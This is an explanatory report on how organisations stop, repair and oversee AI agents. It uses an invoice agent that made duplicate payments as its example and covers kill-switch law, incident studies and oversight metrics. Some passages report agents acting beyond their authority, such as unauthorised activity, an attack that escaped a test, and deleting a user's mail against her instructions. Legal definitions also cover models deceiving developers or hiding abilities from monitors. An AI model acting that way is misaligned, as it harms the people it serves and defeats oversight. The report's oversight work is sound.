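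A provider that supplies a stop button could also blame a customer for not pressing it in time, even if the product gave the customer no warning. Bernard Montel of Tenable, another security company, raised a related concern in TechRadar, saying that calling agents "rogue" is "a dangerous way of deflecting blame". Several kill-switch bills address who must supply such controls and who may order their use.

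### Repairing the damage

The invoice company has stopped its agent, but €75,000 has gone to suppliers who had already been paid. The company first needs to find out exactly what happened. Staff should list the payments from the bank's records, because the agent's own record may be incomplete or wrong. The NCSC recommends keeping logs from the surrounding systems as well as the agent's trace, and making them impossible to alter where feasible, so that investigators can trust them.

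Staff can then cancel any payments that the bank has not yet sent and try to recall those that it has. For the rest, the company can use a **compensating transaction**, which offsets an earlier transaction without erasing it from the records. A supplier that received €1,500 twice will probably send another bill soon, and the company can deduct the extra €1,500 from it. The accounts then show the original payment, the repeat and the deduction, so an auditor can follow what happened.

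Compensation works well here because the company has continuing relationships with its suppliers. It fails if a supplier goes bankrupt before the next bill or if the payment went to a fraudster, who won't send another invoice. Two clerks can also correct the same payment. If one persuades a supplier to return €1,500 while another deducts it from the next bill, the supplier is €1,500 short, so each payment needs one remedy and one person responsible for it.

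Knight Capital's trades show that a transaction can affect people who were not party to it. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and prices moved by more than 10%. Some other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. Even if Knight had reversed its trades, it could not have undone their effect on other people's decisions.

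Records are often easier to restore than money if a good copy exists. ICAEW advises keeping backups on disconnected drives that the agent can't access, since an agent that can delete a file may be able to delete its backup too. Deciding what to restore is harder, and slow detection makes the repair more expensive even if the agent does no further harm. If staff discover after 12 minutes that an agent has corrupted the customer database, they can return to the previous copy and lose 12 minutes of other people's work. If they discover it after nine days, restoring the whole database would erase nine days of correct changes, so they would have to repair the damaged records one by one.

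The agent needs repair as well. The *Joint agency AI guidance* blog recommends keeping earlier versions so that a company can return to one known to behave well. But Wang and colleagues found that a restored agent often repeats the plan that caused the failure. In the invoice example, going back to the version before the update should help unless the new version changed the payment records that the old one reads. Knight returned to code that it believed was safe. It could have found the mistake by testing that code away from the market. Until the invoice company has tested its agent with payments switched off, clerks should handle the corrections themselves, because an agent with the same fault might send the refunds twice.

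Notification should start before the repairs are complete. The suppliers need to know which payment was the repeat and whether to send it back, and the bank needs to know which requests to refuse. If an agent has opened personal files, the people concerned can't watch for misuse until somebody tells them. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Early notices may contain mistakes, but waiting for certainty can take weeks in which the recipients could have protected themselves.

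### When the company can't do without the agent

While the agent is off, 2,000 invoices still arrive each day, so the company needs a fallback, which is a safe state or manual procedure that takes over. Suppose 300 of each day's invoices are urgent and the rest aren't due for 30 days. If a clerk needs ten minutes to match and enter an invoice by hand and a colleague to release it, the urgent invoices take 50 hours a day. The nine clerks normally spend the same amount of time reviewing the agent's payments, so they could keep this up for about four weeks before the postponed invoices started to fall due.

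This plan requires some preparation. The clerks' logins can release payments but may not be able to create them. A clerk with both permissions could pay herself, so the company should require one person to create each payment and another to release it. The clerks also need a system that can list the payments due without the agent.

The clerks also need to be skilled at entering invoices by hand. If they haven't done it for a year and take 20 minutes per invoice, the urgent bills take 100 hours and the company needs 18 clerks. Regular practice on ordinary invoices would therefore help in emergencies as well as in everyday review.

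Without a fallback, managers will be reluctant to use a stop control even if it works perfectly. Suppose an alarm sounds and the owner can either stop the agent now or spend half an hour finding out whether the alarm is real. If it is real, waiting lets another €187,500 go out. Let q be the chance that it is real and S the cost of stopping. Treating all of that money as lost, she should stop at once when

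q × €187,500 > S

Suppose a stop would last a day, and each urgent bill that goes unpaid costs the company €500 in penalties and held-up deliveries. With no fallback, all 300 go unpaid and S is €150,000, so she should stop only if she is at least 80% sure that the alarm is real. If the clerks can pay all but 15 of the urgent bills by hand, S is €7,500, and a 4% chance is enough. The button is the same in both cases. (If the suppliers would return most of the money, she should be surer in either case, which makes the missing fallback matter even more.)

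Knight faced a similar choice, because disconnecting SMARS would have left customers' orders unfilled. SMARS normally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. Waymo had passengers in its cars while it was deciding whether to suspend its San Francisco service. In both cases, stopping the system would have disrupted people who depended on it.

Cyber-security planners treat this as an ordinary part of preparing for an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, advises organisations to make sure they can isolate and recover compromised systems while keeping critical services running. He was writing about attackers, but an organisation that can isolate a hacked payment system can use much the same plan for its own faulty agent.

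A fallback doesn't always need people. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber-security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, suggests considering alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping processes of little value. Ordinary software could match a regular supplier's bill to an order when the amounts agree exactly. If it handled 200 of the 300 urgent bills, the clerks would have 100 left, or about 17 hours of work at 10 minutes each. They could keep up even if each bill took 20 minutes.

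The company should prepare a way to switch back to the manual process before it comes to depend on the agent. In the first month, the clerks still remember that process, the old software probably still works, and switching back for a day is only inconvenient. A few years later, the company may have moved the clerks to other jobs and cancelled the old software, and its suppliers may expect payment within hours. The owner could still stop the agent in a minute, but she would have to be almost certain of a disaster before she did.

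## Who has the legal power to stop an agent

The invoice company doesn't need permission to switch off its own agent. The law matters when the company doesn't want to stop the agent, can't stop it without another firm's help, or when someone else stops it against the company's wishes.

The term "kill switch" covers three separate questions: who must be able to stop a system, who may order a stop, and who is responsible if the stop comes too late or is a mistake. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a case in which different parties held these roles. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access in stages until 1 July. The department had the authority to order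 the stop, Anthropic had the technical control to carry it out, and customers whose agents ran on those models had to find a substitute.

The table applies the three questions to a system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. One company can fill several of these roles.

| Party | Must it be able to stop the system? | May it order a stop? | What it answers for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployer | Yes, it must suspend its own use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk | Only within its own organisation | Failing to suspend, or appointing unsuitable overseers |
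| Provider | Yes, it must build in a stop control | It can cut off customers as far as its contracts allow | Supplying a system that people can't stop |
| Cloud host | No | It can suspend a customer as far as its contracts allow | Breaking its contracts |
| Regulator | No | It can require correction, withdrawal or recall | Its decisions, if the company challenges them |
| Court | No | Yes, against the parties before it | Its reasoning, on appeal |

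Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies. He found none in force that covers the servers an agent runs on, and none that obliges the firms behind one agent to help each other stop it. The invoice company therefore has to get that help by contract. Its agreements with the model provider, the cloud host and the bank should specify who may request a stop, how the other party checks that the request is genuine, how quickly it must act, and who may restart the service.

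### What the AI Act requires of overseers and deployers

High-risk systems are those used for purposes that the Act lists, such as hiring, judging people's creditworthiness or running critical infrastructure, and those that serve as safety parts in regulated products. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
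- remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The article doesn't mention time, so a clerk with too many payments to check could still meet all three conditions. A regulator might interpret "support" to include enough staff, but that interpretation could be disputed.

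Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and report serious incidents. A provider or deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

None of this applies yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Even then, the duties will probably not cover the invoice agent, which sends €3 million a day, because paying suppliers isn't on the list. If the company used an agent to rank job applicants, that agent would need a stop button even if it only made recommendations. The Act sorts systems mainly by the danger to people's health, safety and rights, so a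 company whose main risk is losing money has to set its own standard.

Articles 14 and 26 are still a reasonable model for that standard, but they leave a lot open. For example, the Act doesn't define a "safe state". For the invoice agent, a workable definition might be that the bank refuses the agent's login, every payment is either sent or cancelled, and the company's ledger matches the bank's. The published standards add little. According to Perez, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 offers only guidance on returning to an earlier version and turning features off. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework calls for mechanisms to deactivate a system, but it is voluntary.

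The deployer's duty to suspend is also weak, because it applies when using the system according to the provider's instructions may present a risk, and a deployer usually can't inspect the model. It may learn of a fault only from the harm. Perez also notes that a company legally becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. The firm that trained the model and still runs it then owes the new provider information and technical access, mainly for proving compliance. The legal duty to stop the system can therefore pass to a company less able to stop it.

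### Stop duties in algorithmic trading

Securities law is more exact. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. A firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must either have access to the kill functionality or be in direct contact at all times with someone who does. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of an event. The trading system must also shut off automatically after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

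The US market access rule, 15c3-5, requires brokers with access to a market to block orders before they reach it if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if they look erroneous or duplicated. It doesn't require a kill button. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, with limited exceptions, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC penalised Knight Capital under this rule.

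Cancelling unexecuted orders would have done nothing about the shares Knight had already bought, and SMARS was making about 1,500 trades a second. The American rule requires a capital limit that can block orders. Knight had not connected one, but a working limit would have blocked orders before anyone used a kill control. The EU regulation requires limits on orders as well. A kill control is still useful for faults that stay within the limits, as the invoice agent's repeated payments did.

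Rules for trading can be this specific because the harmful action is always an order, with a price and a size, sent to a known venue. The AI Act has to cover both job applications and power grids, so it can't easily name the action to cancel. A rule for payment agents could name it, and might require companies to be able to cancel all unsent payments at once and trace each payment to the agent that created it, and to have a person restart the agent after an automatic stop.

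### Orders from regulators and courts

Once the high-risk duties apply, a national authority that finds a system in breach can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days, or sooner if the authority sets a shorter deadline. At the invoice agent's normal rate, 15 working days of repeated payments would come to €45 million. This power is meant to keep bad products off the market, and Perez notes that no public authority gets power over the stop button itself. The Act sets the order in which the parties must tell each other about a problem, but it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

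The authority also has to know about the fault. Providers generally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died and two if the incident is among the most widespread. The model behind an agent falls under separate rules, which let the European Commission require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, and had not said whether it reported its agent's breach of the Australian government site to the EU's AI Office. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about what companies must report may partly explain this.

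American law has a similar gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect in January 2027) require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Perez points out that neither law gives the recipient of these reports any power to interrupt the model.

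Courts can order almost anyone to stop, but somebody has to notice the harm and bring a case. The order also binds only certain parties, who may find ways around it. A US court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and added a warning screen, which the court found was designed to deter buyers. The court held Apple in contempt. An order to delete a model is even harder to check, because anyone can copy a model in secret. When the Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum destroy models trained on its users' faces, the agency had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had complied.

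The victim of an agent may be the one that stops it. Hugging Face ended the July attack with its own defences before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The right to defend oneself against a break-in like that is fairly clear. A website owner's right to block an agent that merely visits is less clear. LinkedIn spent more than five years in court over blocking hiQ, whose software copied public profiles. LinkedIn eventually won on its contract terms and a settlement, so no court had to recognise a general right to exclude such software. Perez expects disputes over blocking AI agents to start from cases like this one.

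### Whether missing law is what prevents stops

Perez used 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database to test whether harmful systems keep running mainly because nobody has the authority to stop them. If so, new laws would be the obvious remedy. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read the reports and judged whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether anything could have. Perez settled disagreements by applying rules he had fixed in advance and reviewing hard cases himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

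In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came mostly from institutions:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A private decision | 76 | Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day |
| An order from an agency or government | 58 | US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX |
| A court order | 41 | A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro |
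| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | |

In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, someone could have stopped the system and didn't. Perez describes an escalator accident, not included in his data, that shows how this can happen even with a simple control. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and became trapped. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which any of them was entitled to use, and he died ten days later.

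In the remaining 632 incidents, Perez judged that a stop was possible but absent. The gap was legal in 506 of them and technical in 126. The "four in five" figure is the legal share of these 632 incidents, and it is easy to misquote. Legal gaps account for only 52% of all the incidents that nobody stopped.

The 80% without a stop also isn't a failure rate for stop controls, because the database collects things that went wrong and seldom includes cases where a stop prevented harm. Perez also doesn't count a withdrawal as a stop if it comes after the harm is complete. For example, Perez records a security robot that bumped into a child in a shopping mall as unstopped, although the mall withdrew its robots within days.

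The legal share depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez instructed both models to classify harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. His reason was that the main thing missing is a duty to remove such content, but he also recorded that screening it reliably beforehand isn't technically feasible. Both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those 249 counted as technical, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. Perez's own check reclassified only the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, which lowered the share to 68%.

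Perez's main example of a legal gap is also debatable. American courts used COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, for years after journalists documented racial disparities in its scores. Perez says no institution was set up to review or withdraw it. But the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard a challenge and allowed judges to keep using COMPAS with some cautions, which suggests that the court had the power to stop its use and declined to. The two language models were also inconsistent on this distinction. They agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60% of incidents, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.32, where 1 is perfect.

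The result is reversed for agents. Among cases where an agent could have been stopped but wasn't because the technical means or the legal power was missing, the means was missing in 30 and the power in 5. Of those 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents, so the study offers very little evidence about systems like the invoice agent.

The general conclusion that stopping AI is mostly a legal problem seems plausible for deepfakes and biased scoring but doesn't carry over to agents. Perez reports this reversal himself, and makes the good point that a control may be missing because no law required anyone to build it. Legislators can fill a technical gap by requiring the control, if engineers know how to build it. But the invoice company seldom lacks permission to stop its agent. A law that let a regulator stop the agent would help the company's suppliers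 if the company refused to act, but it wouldn't help a clerk notice duplicate payments.

### Laws and bills that let a government order a stop

Only seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only those of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam apply to the running system. The UK had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. In the United States, the White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September recommends controls and audits but doesn't mention halting a system.

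Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It was still a bill in early October. The table compares it with the Korean and Vietnamese laws and with two failed Californian bills, S.B. 1047 on the most powerful models and the PAUSE Act on companion chatbots.

| Law or bill | Whom it covers | What triggers a stop | Who decides | Safeguards |
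| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea, in force | Developers, providers and users of "intelligent information technology" | Imminent harm to life or body | The head of any central government agency | The recipient may refuse for good cause |
| Vietnam, in force since March 2026 | AI developers and providers | A serious incident | The company, or the state agency "when necessary" | The agency may order reassessment instead |
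| AI Kill Switch Act, proposed | Companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from an AI system that took over $100 million of computing to develop | A "covered incident" | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Proportionality, reconsideration and court review |
| S.B. 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Developers of the most powerful models | Conditions the developer sets in advance | The developer | It must weigh disruption to critical infrastructure |
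| PAUSE Act, not enacted | Companion chatbots | A user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours | The pause is automatic, and a person at the company decides what follows | The company may not present the pause as a punishment |

The Kill Switch Act would cover the invoice company's model provider, if the provider were large enough, but not the invoice company. Providers would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. After an order, they would have to preserve the model and its operating data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that they had complied, which the department would then check. Violations of these emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day.

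A covered incident is interference with a lawful shutdown, unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage, an AI system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitor, or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. A loss-of-control scenario has no minimum level of harm, so an incident can qualify without reaching the figures for deaths or damage. If the model behind Yue's mail agent had met the size thresholds, a lawyer could argue that deleting her messages against her instructions qualified. An order must be proportionate, though, so the department could hardly shut down a whole model over one user's deleted messages.

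In another respect the trigger is very narrow, because the bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing. Lawmakers cited the Hugging Face attack in support of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), but that attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests. The bill defines adversarial testing as taking place in a controlled environment, so the agents arguably left the test when they reached another company's computers. The text doesn't settle this, perhaps because the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

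The bill also wouldn't let the department give an order before harm or misbehaviour occurs, even with strong evidence that it is about to. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the department could give an order only after determining that a covered incident has occurred.

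A second House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, is closer to the invoice company's needs but much weaker. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it in September 2026. Common Dreams reports that it would direct NIST to publish standards and voluntary guidelines for deploying agents safely. These would advise companies on oversight, but the bill would not give anyone a new power to stop their agents.

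### The danger of abuse

Anyone who can stop AI systems has power over the people who depend on them. A government could use that power to punish a company that displeased it, or to disable its critics' tools during an election. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* notes that the House bill could give Washington significant new power over the largest AI companies. Perez adds that impersonation is a danger, because a system that obeys anyone who plausibly claims authority can be hijacked as easily as it can be stopped.

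To suspend one agent and leave others running, someone has to know which agent did what and on whose behalf, but holding that information is itself a danger. If Anthropic had recorded every user's nationality, it could have cut off fewer people in June, but it would also have held a register that a government might demand for other purposes. A partial answer is to give each agent an identifier that can be traced to a person only under a separate legal order. A host could then block the agent without learning who owns it.

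Lieu answers the general objection by arguing that the government already has such power in a worse form. He writes that in June Washington had to improvise with a trade instrument that had no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. This is partly persuasive, because a statute with a stated trigger gives a company something to contest, whereas the department disclosed no specific national-security finding to justify its June order. But the new law would not repeal the old powers, so a government that disliked its limits could go back to export controls.

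**Narrow triggers** help most when an outsider can check them. An outsider can confirm that ten people died, but whether a model pursued an unintended goal is a judgement, and the bill leaves it to the same official who wants the stop.

**Requiring several key holders to agree** makes a stop order harder to abuse but slower to issue in an emergency. Suppose that each of three officials can be reached in time 90% of the time, and that each would agree to an abusive order 10% of the time. If any one of them can order a stop, 99.9% of genuine emergencies get a stop order, but an abusive order also succeeds 27% of the time. If all three must agree, the figures are 73% and 0.1%. If two must agree, they are 97% and 2.8%, which looks like the best balance. These figures assume that the officials judge independently. The House bill has the Secretary of Homeland Security consult the Secretary of Commerce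 and the Director of National Intelligence, but it doesn't require their consent, and the same president appoints all three.

**Judicial review** under the bill comes after the stop. The provider can ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the department doesn't respond within five days, the request counts as refused. The provider can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Courts can act quickly when they have to, but a small customer may go out of business before the provider wins. The bill gives customers no right to appeal or to receive compensation.

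The bill sets no **expiry** for emergency orders and no conditions for resuming service. Perez proposes that every order state its reasons, lapse after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary, and specify who may certify that the system is fit to return.

Expiry also eases the conflict between speed and consent. One official could order a stop that lasts, say, 72 hours, and only a court could extend it. The government could then act at once on thin evidence, but it would need better evidence to continue. A three-day stop can still do damage, particularly just before an election, so the law would also have to prevent an official from reissuing the order when it lapsed.

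Even a justified stop can hurt people who had nothing to do with the fault. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a defined minimum of service, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments, while their AI is off. He found no existing law that imposes this duty. The duty would protect the public from a mistaken stop order as well as from a faulty agent.

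## Measuring whether oversight works

A law can require the invoice company to train its clerks and install a stop control, but somebody still has to find out whether the clerks catch wrong payments and whether payments stop when someone uses the control.

The company can measure inputs, activity or results. Inputs include staff, training and written procedures. Activity is what those staff do, such as reviewing and overriding payments. Results are the errors they catch, the time they take to stop the agent, and the losses they prevent. If nine trained clerks reviewed 600 payments a day and missed every error, the company would still score well on inputs and activity.

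### Seven indicators of human sovereignty

Gondauri and Batiashvili suggest that future research could measure human-sovereignty capacity with seven indicators. The table lists a way a company could score well on each indicator and a result it could measure instead.

| Indicator | How a company could score well | A result to measure instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-governance roles | Name an owner for the agent | How often the owner answers within five minutes |
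| Training coverage | Send every clerk on a course | Wrong payments the clerks catch afterwards |
| Audit competence | Hire certified auditors | Known faults the auditors find |
| Escalation protocols | Write down whom to call | Minutes until that person decides |
| Board-level oversight | Put the agent on the board's agenda | Limits the board changed after a bad test |
| Appeal mechanisms | Publish an address for complaints | Days until a wronged supplier gets its money |
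| Documented override procedures | Write a manual | Whether a clerk can stop the agent by following it |

Nearly all of these are inputs, though audit competence could count as a result if someone tests the auditors, and an appeal mechanism produces useful data once suppliers use it. Inputs are still worth checking before an agent goes live, when the company has few results. A missing input is more informative than one that is in place. Knight Capital had no procedure for its trading fault, and its staff improvised badly, but a written procedure would not have proved that they could follow it.

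Gondauri and Batiashvili list nine indicators for studies of particular industries. Three measure activity: the share of AI-assisted decisions that a person reviews, how often overrides occur, and how often automated decisions are reversed. The others include whether logs are complete, whether model documentation is available, and software downtime. None of the nine measures how many errors reviewers miss or how long it takes to stop an agent.

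The paper also has no data on override capacity. Its formula uses a job forecast as a proxy for human judgement, and that forecast could prove correct even if nobody in the economy could stop an agent.

### What an overseer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. Its framework, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, also lists what a person needs to intervene: authority, skill, willingness, an accurate picture of the situation, and coordination with others who share the job. The intervention must also be feasible, which depends on how often she has to intervene, the effort and cost, how urgent the case is, the risk of acting or not acting, and the organisation's policies.

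These conditions are abstract, but the invoice company can turn each into something it can observe:

| Condition | What to observe |
| --- | --- |
| Authority | Whether each clerk's own login can hold a payment and stop the agent, and how often managers reverse her decisions |
| Skill | The share of known errors she catches, by type |
| Willingness | Minutes between her first doubt and her first action |
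| Situation awareness | Whether she can say, with her screen blank, what the agent has paid a supplier this week |
| Coordination | Whether anyone acts when two people could, and whether both correct the same payment |
| Frequency | Reviews per clerk per hour |
| Effort | Steps and minutes needed to hold a payment |
| Cost | Money lost through a needless stop |
| Priority | Time left before the bank's cut-off when a payment reaches her |
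| Risk | Half-finished payments and other damage that a stop leaves behind |
| Policies | Whether clerks, asked separately, agree on when they may stop the agent |

Willingness to stop an AI agent is probably the hardest part of oversight to test, because a clerk who suspects a drill has nothing to lose by pressing the stop button. What happened to the last clerk who raised a false alarm may be better evidence than a drill.

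Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down each person's role revealed that two overseers might each leave a decision to the other. This suggests that the template can expose design faults on paper, but the researchers didn't measure whether it reduced harm. They also warn that regulators' criteria for human oversight are hard to turn into tests. For example, the AI Act sets no numerical threshold for "necessary competence", though a company that knows what its errors cost can choose its own.

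### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is the share of an agent's reviewed actions that people block, change or reverse. Most payment software could report it at no extra cost. A low rate may mean that the agent performs well or that the reviewers aren't paying attention.

Suppose two companies each review 600 payments a day, averaging €4,000, and their clerks never hold a correct one:

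| | Good agent, attentive clerks | Poor agent, inattentive clerks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong payments a day | 3 | 12 |
| Share the clerks catch | 80% | 20% |
| Payments overridden a day | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Override rate | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Wrong payments that go out | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| Daily loss | €2,400 | €38,400 |

The override rate is the same, although one company loses 16 times as much as the other.

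Real clerks also hold correct payments, which makes the override rate even less informative. If the attentive clerks wrongly hold 3% of correct payments, that adds about 18 overrides a day to the 2.4 justified ones and brings the rate to 3.4%. A clerk who ignored the evidence and held 3% of payments at random would have nearly the same rate. A manager who set a target for overrides would probably get more of them, but not necessarily more justified ones.

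The rate can still alert the owner to a change. If it halves in the week after a software update, either the agent has improved or something has gone wrong with the reviews, and the owner should find out which. It is also useful to compare the rates of clerks who are randomly assigned payments to review, because they all review the same agent's work.

### Planting known errors

A seeded test can separate the two explanations. The company plants faulty payments among real ones and counts how many the clerks catch. The payment software has to block the planted payments at the last step, so that no money leaves if a clerk releases one.

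Planting 60 errors in one day would put errors in a tenth of the queue, and clerks who had found several before lunch would start checking more carefully. Planting three a day for 20 working days is more realistic, although it still doubles the number of errors. Someone outside the payments team should choose the planted errors and keep the list.

Suppose the clerks catch 48 of the 60 errors, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 88%. The reviews pay for themselves if the clerks catch at least 20% of errors, so the company can be confident that the reviews are worth keeping.

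The average can hide a weakness, so the company should also look at each type of error:

| Planted error | Planted | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed bank details | 20 | 19 |
| Wrong amount | 20 | 18 |
| Repeated bill | 20 | 11 |

If 60% of the agent's real errors were repeated bills and the other two types made up 20% each, the clerks would catch about 70% of them instead of 80%. The company should therefore plant errors in proportions similar to the real ones, or reweight the results to match.

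Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into three steps that help explain the nine missed bills. The information has to be available, the reviewer has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. If the clerk's screen didn't show the earlier payment, more training won't help. If it did and she overlooked it, the cause may be the layout or her workload. If she saw the payment but mistook it for a monthly fee, she needs to know more about the supplier.

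The test also lets the company estimate how often the agent is wrong. If clerks correctly block 0.4% of payments and catch 80% of planted errors, the agent's error rate is about 0.4% / 0.8, or 0.5%. If they caught only 20% of planted errors, the same 0.4% would imply an error rate of about 2%. This assumes that real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones.

A clerk could catch all 60 errors by holding every payment, so the company must also count the correct payments she holds. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person tries to tell a signal from background noise. The usual measure of how well she does so is

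d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct payments held)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. With 80% caught and 3% wrongly held, d′ is 0.84 + 1.88, or about 2.7. Suppose a manager then reprimands the clerks for missing errors, and they start catching 90% but wrongly hold 10%. Now d′ is about 2.6. They have become more cautious without getting any better at telling right payments from wrong ones. The extra catches save €1,200 a day, but at €50 each the extra delays cost about €2,100.

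Gaube and colleagues' most demanding standard is that a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. On the 600 reviewed payments, the agent's errors would cost €12,000 a day without review. With clerks who catch 80% of errors and wrongly hold 3% of correct payments, the daily cost falls to about €5,700: €2,400 in missed errors, €2,400 for reviews and €900 for delays. The pair therefore outperforms the agent alone, but to compare the pair with the clerks alone, the company would need to know how many mistakes the clerks make when entering invoices by hand.

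Sixty errors are too few to judge individual clerks. Each of the nine would see about seven, and the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate of a clerk who caught five of seven runs from 36% to 92%. A seeded test also covers only errors that someone thought to plant, and it doesn't cover the 1,400 payments a day that no clerk reviews.

### Stop drills

A company has to stop its payment agent in a drill to find out how quickly it can do so. If the drill begins with an instruction to press the stop button, it measures only how long the stop takes to carry out. To also measure how long staff take to notice a problem and decide to act, the company can make the agent send repeated €1 payments to one of the company's own accounts without warning the clerks. Someone then records when the first repeat goes out, when a clerk notices, when somebody decides to stop the agent, and when the last payment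 takes effect.

The last of these times should come from the bank's records, because a screen that shows the agent as "stopped" may mean only that its software has received the command. Staff should also try the agent's old login, look for scheduled payments, and check the next morning that nothing has restarted the agent.

Then the clerks should run the fallback for half a day with the agent off, on a quiet day, so that they discover any shortfall before a real fault. If entering each urgent invoice takes 12 minutes instead of the planned 10, they can pay 250 a day rather than 300.

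Suppose the company can bear a loss of €100,000 from one fault. If a fault costs €6,250 a minute, the company has 16 minutes to stop the agent. Ten unannounced drills take 9, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 49 minutes. The average is 15.6 minutes, just within the limit. But the slowest drill, which took place while the owner was at lunch, would have cost about €306,000 in a real fault. The company should apply the limit to the slowest drill rather than the average, and run some drills at awkward times.

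Suppose the company has run 30 drills, including those ten, and no payment went out after a stop. With 95% confidence, this rules out only failure rates above about 10%, because if stops failed 10% of the time, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Ruling out failure rates above 5% takes 59 drills without a failure, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 299.

Interrupting staff for 299 drills is impractical, but a company can test parts of the stop automatically. Each night, software could create a test login, revoke it, and check that the bank refuses a payment made with it. That would reach 299 tests in about ten months. These tests wouldn't show whether anybody notices a fault, so the company would still need some drills with people. A change in the agent's software or the bank's connection makes earlier results less relevant.

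### From measurements to permission

A checklist in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes predefined thresholds that trigger an automatic intervention or hand a case to a person. The thresholds need numbers, and these depend on what a company can afford to lose. The invoice company's scorecard might look like this:

| Measure | Latest result | Start if | Expand if | Narrow if | Suspend if |
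| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors caught, out of 60 | 48 | At least 44 | At least 52 | Below 44 | Below 30 |
| Repeated bills caught, out of 20 | 11 | At least 10 | At least 15 | Below 10 | Below 5 |
| Agent's estimated error rate | 0.5% | At most 1% | At most 0.3% | Above 1% | Above 2% |
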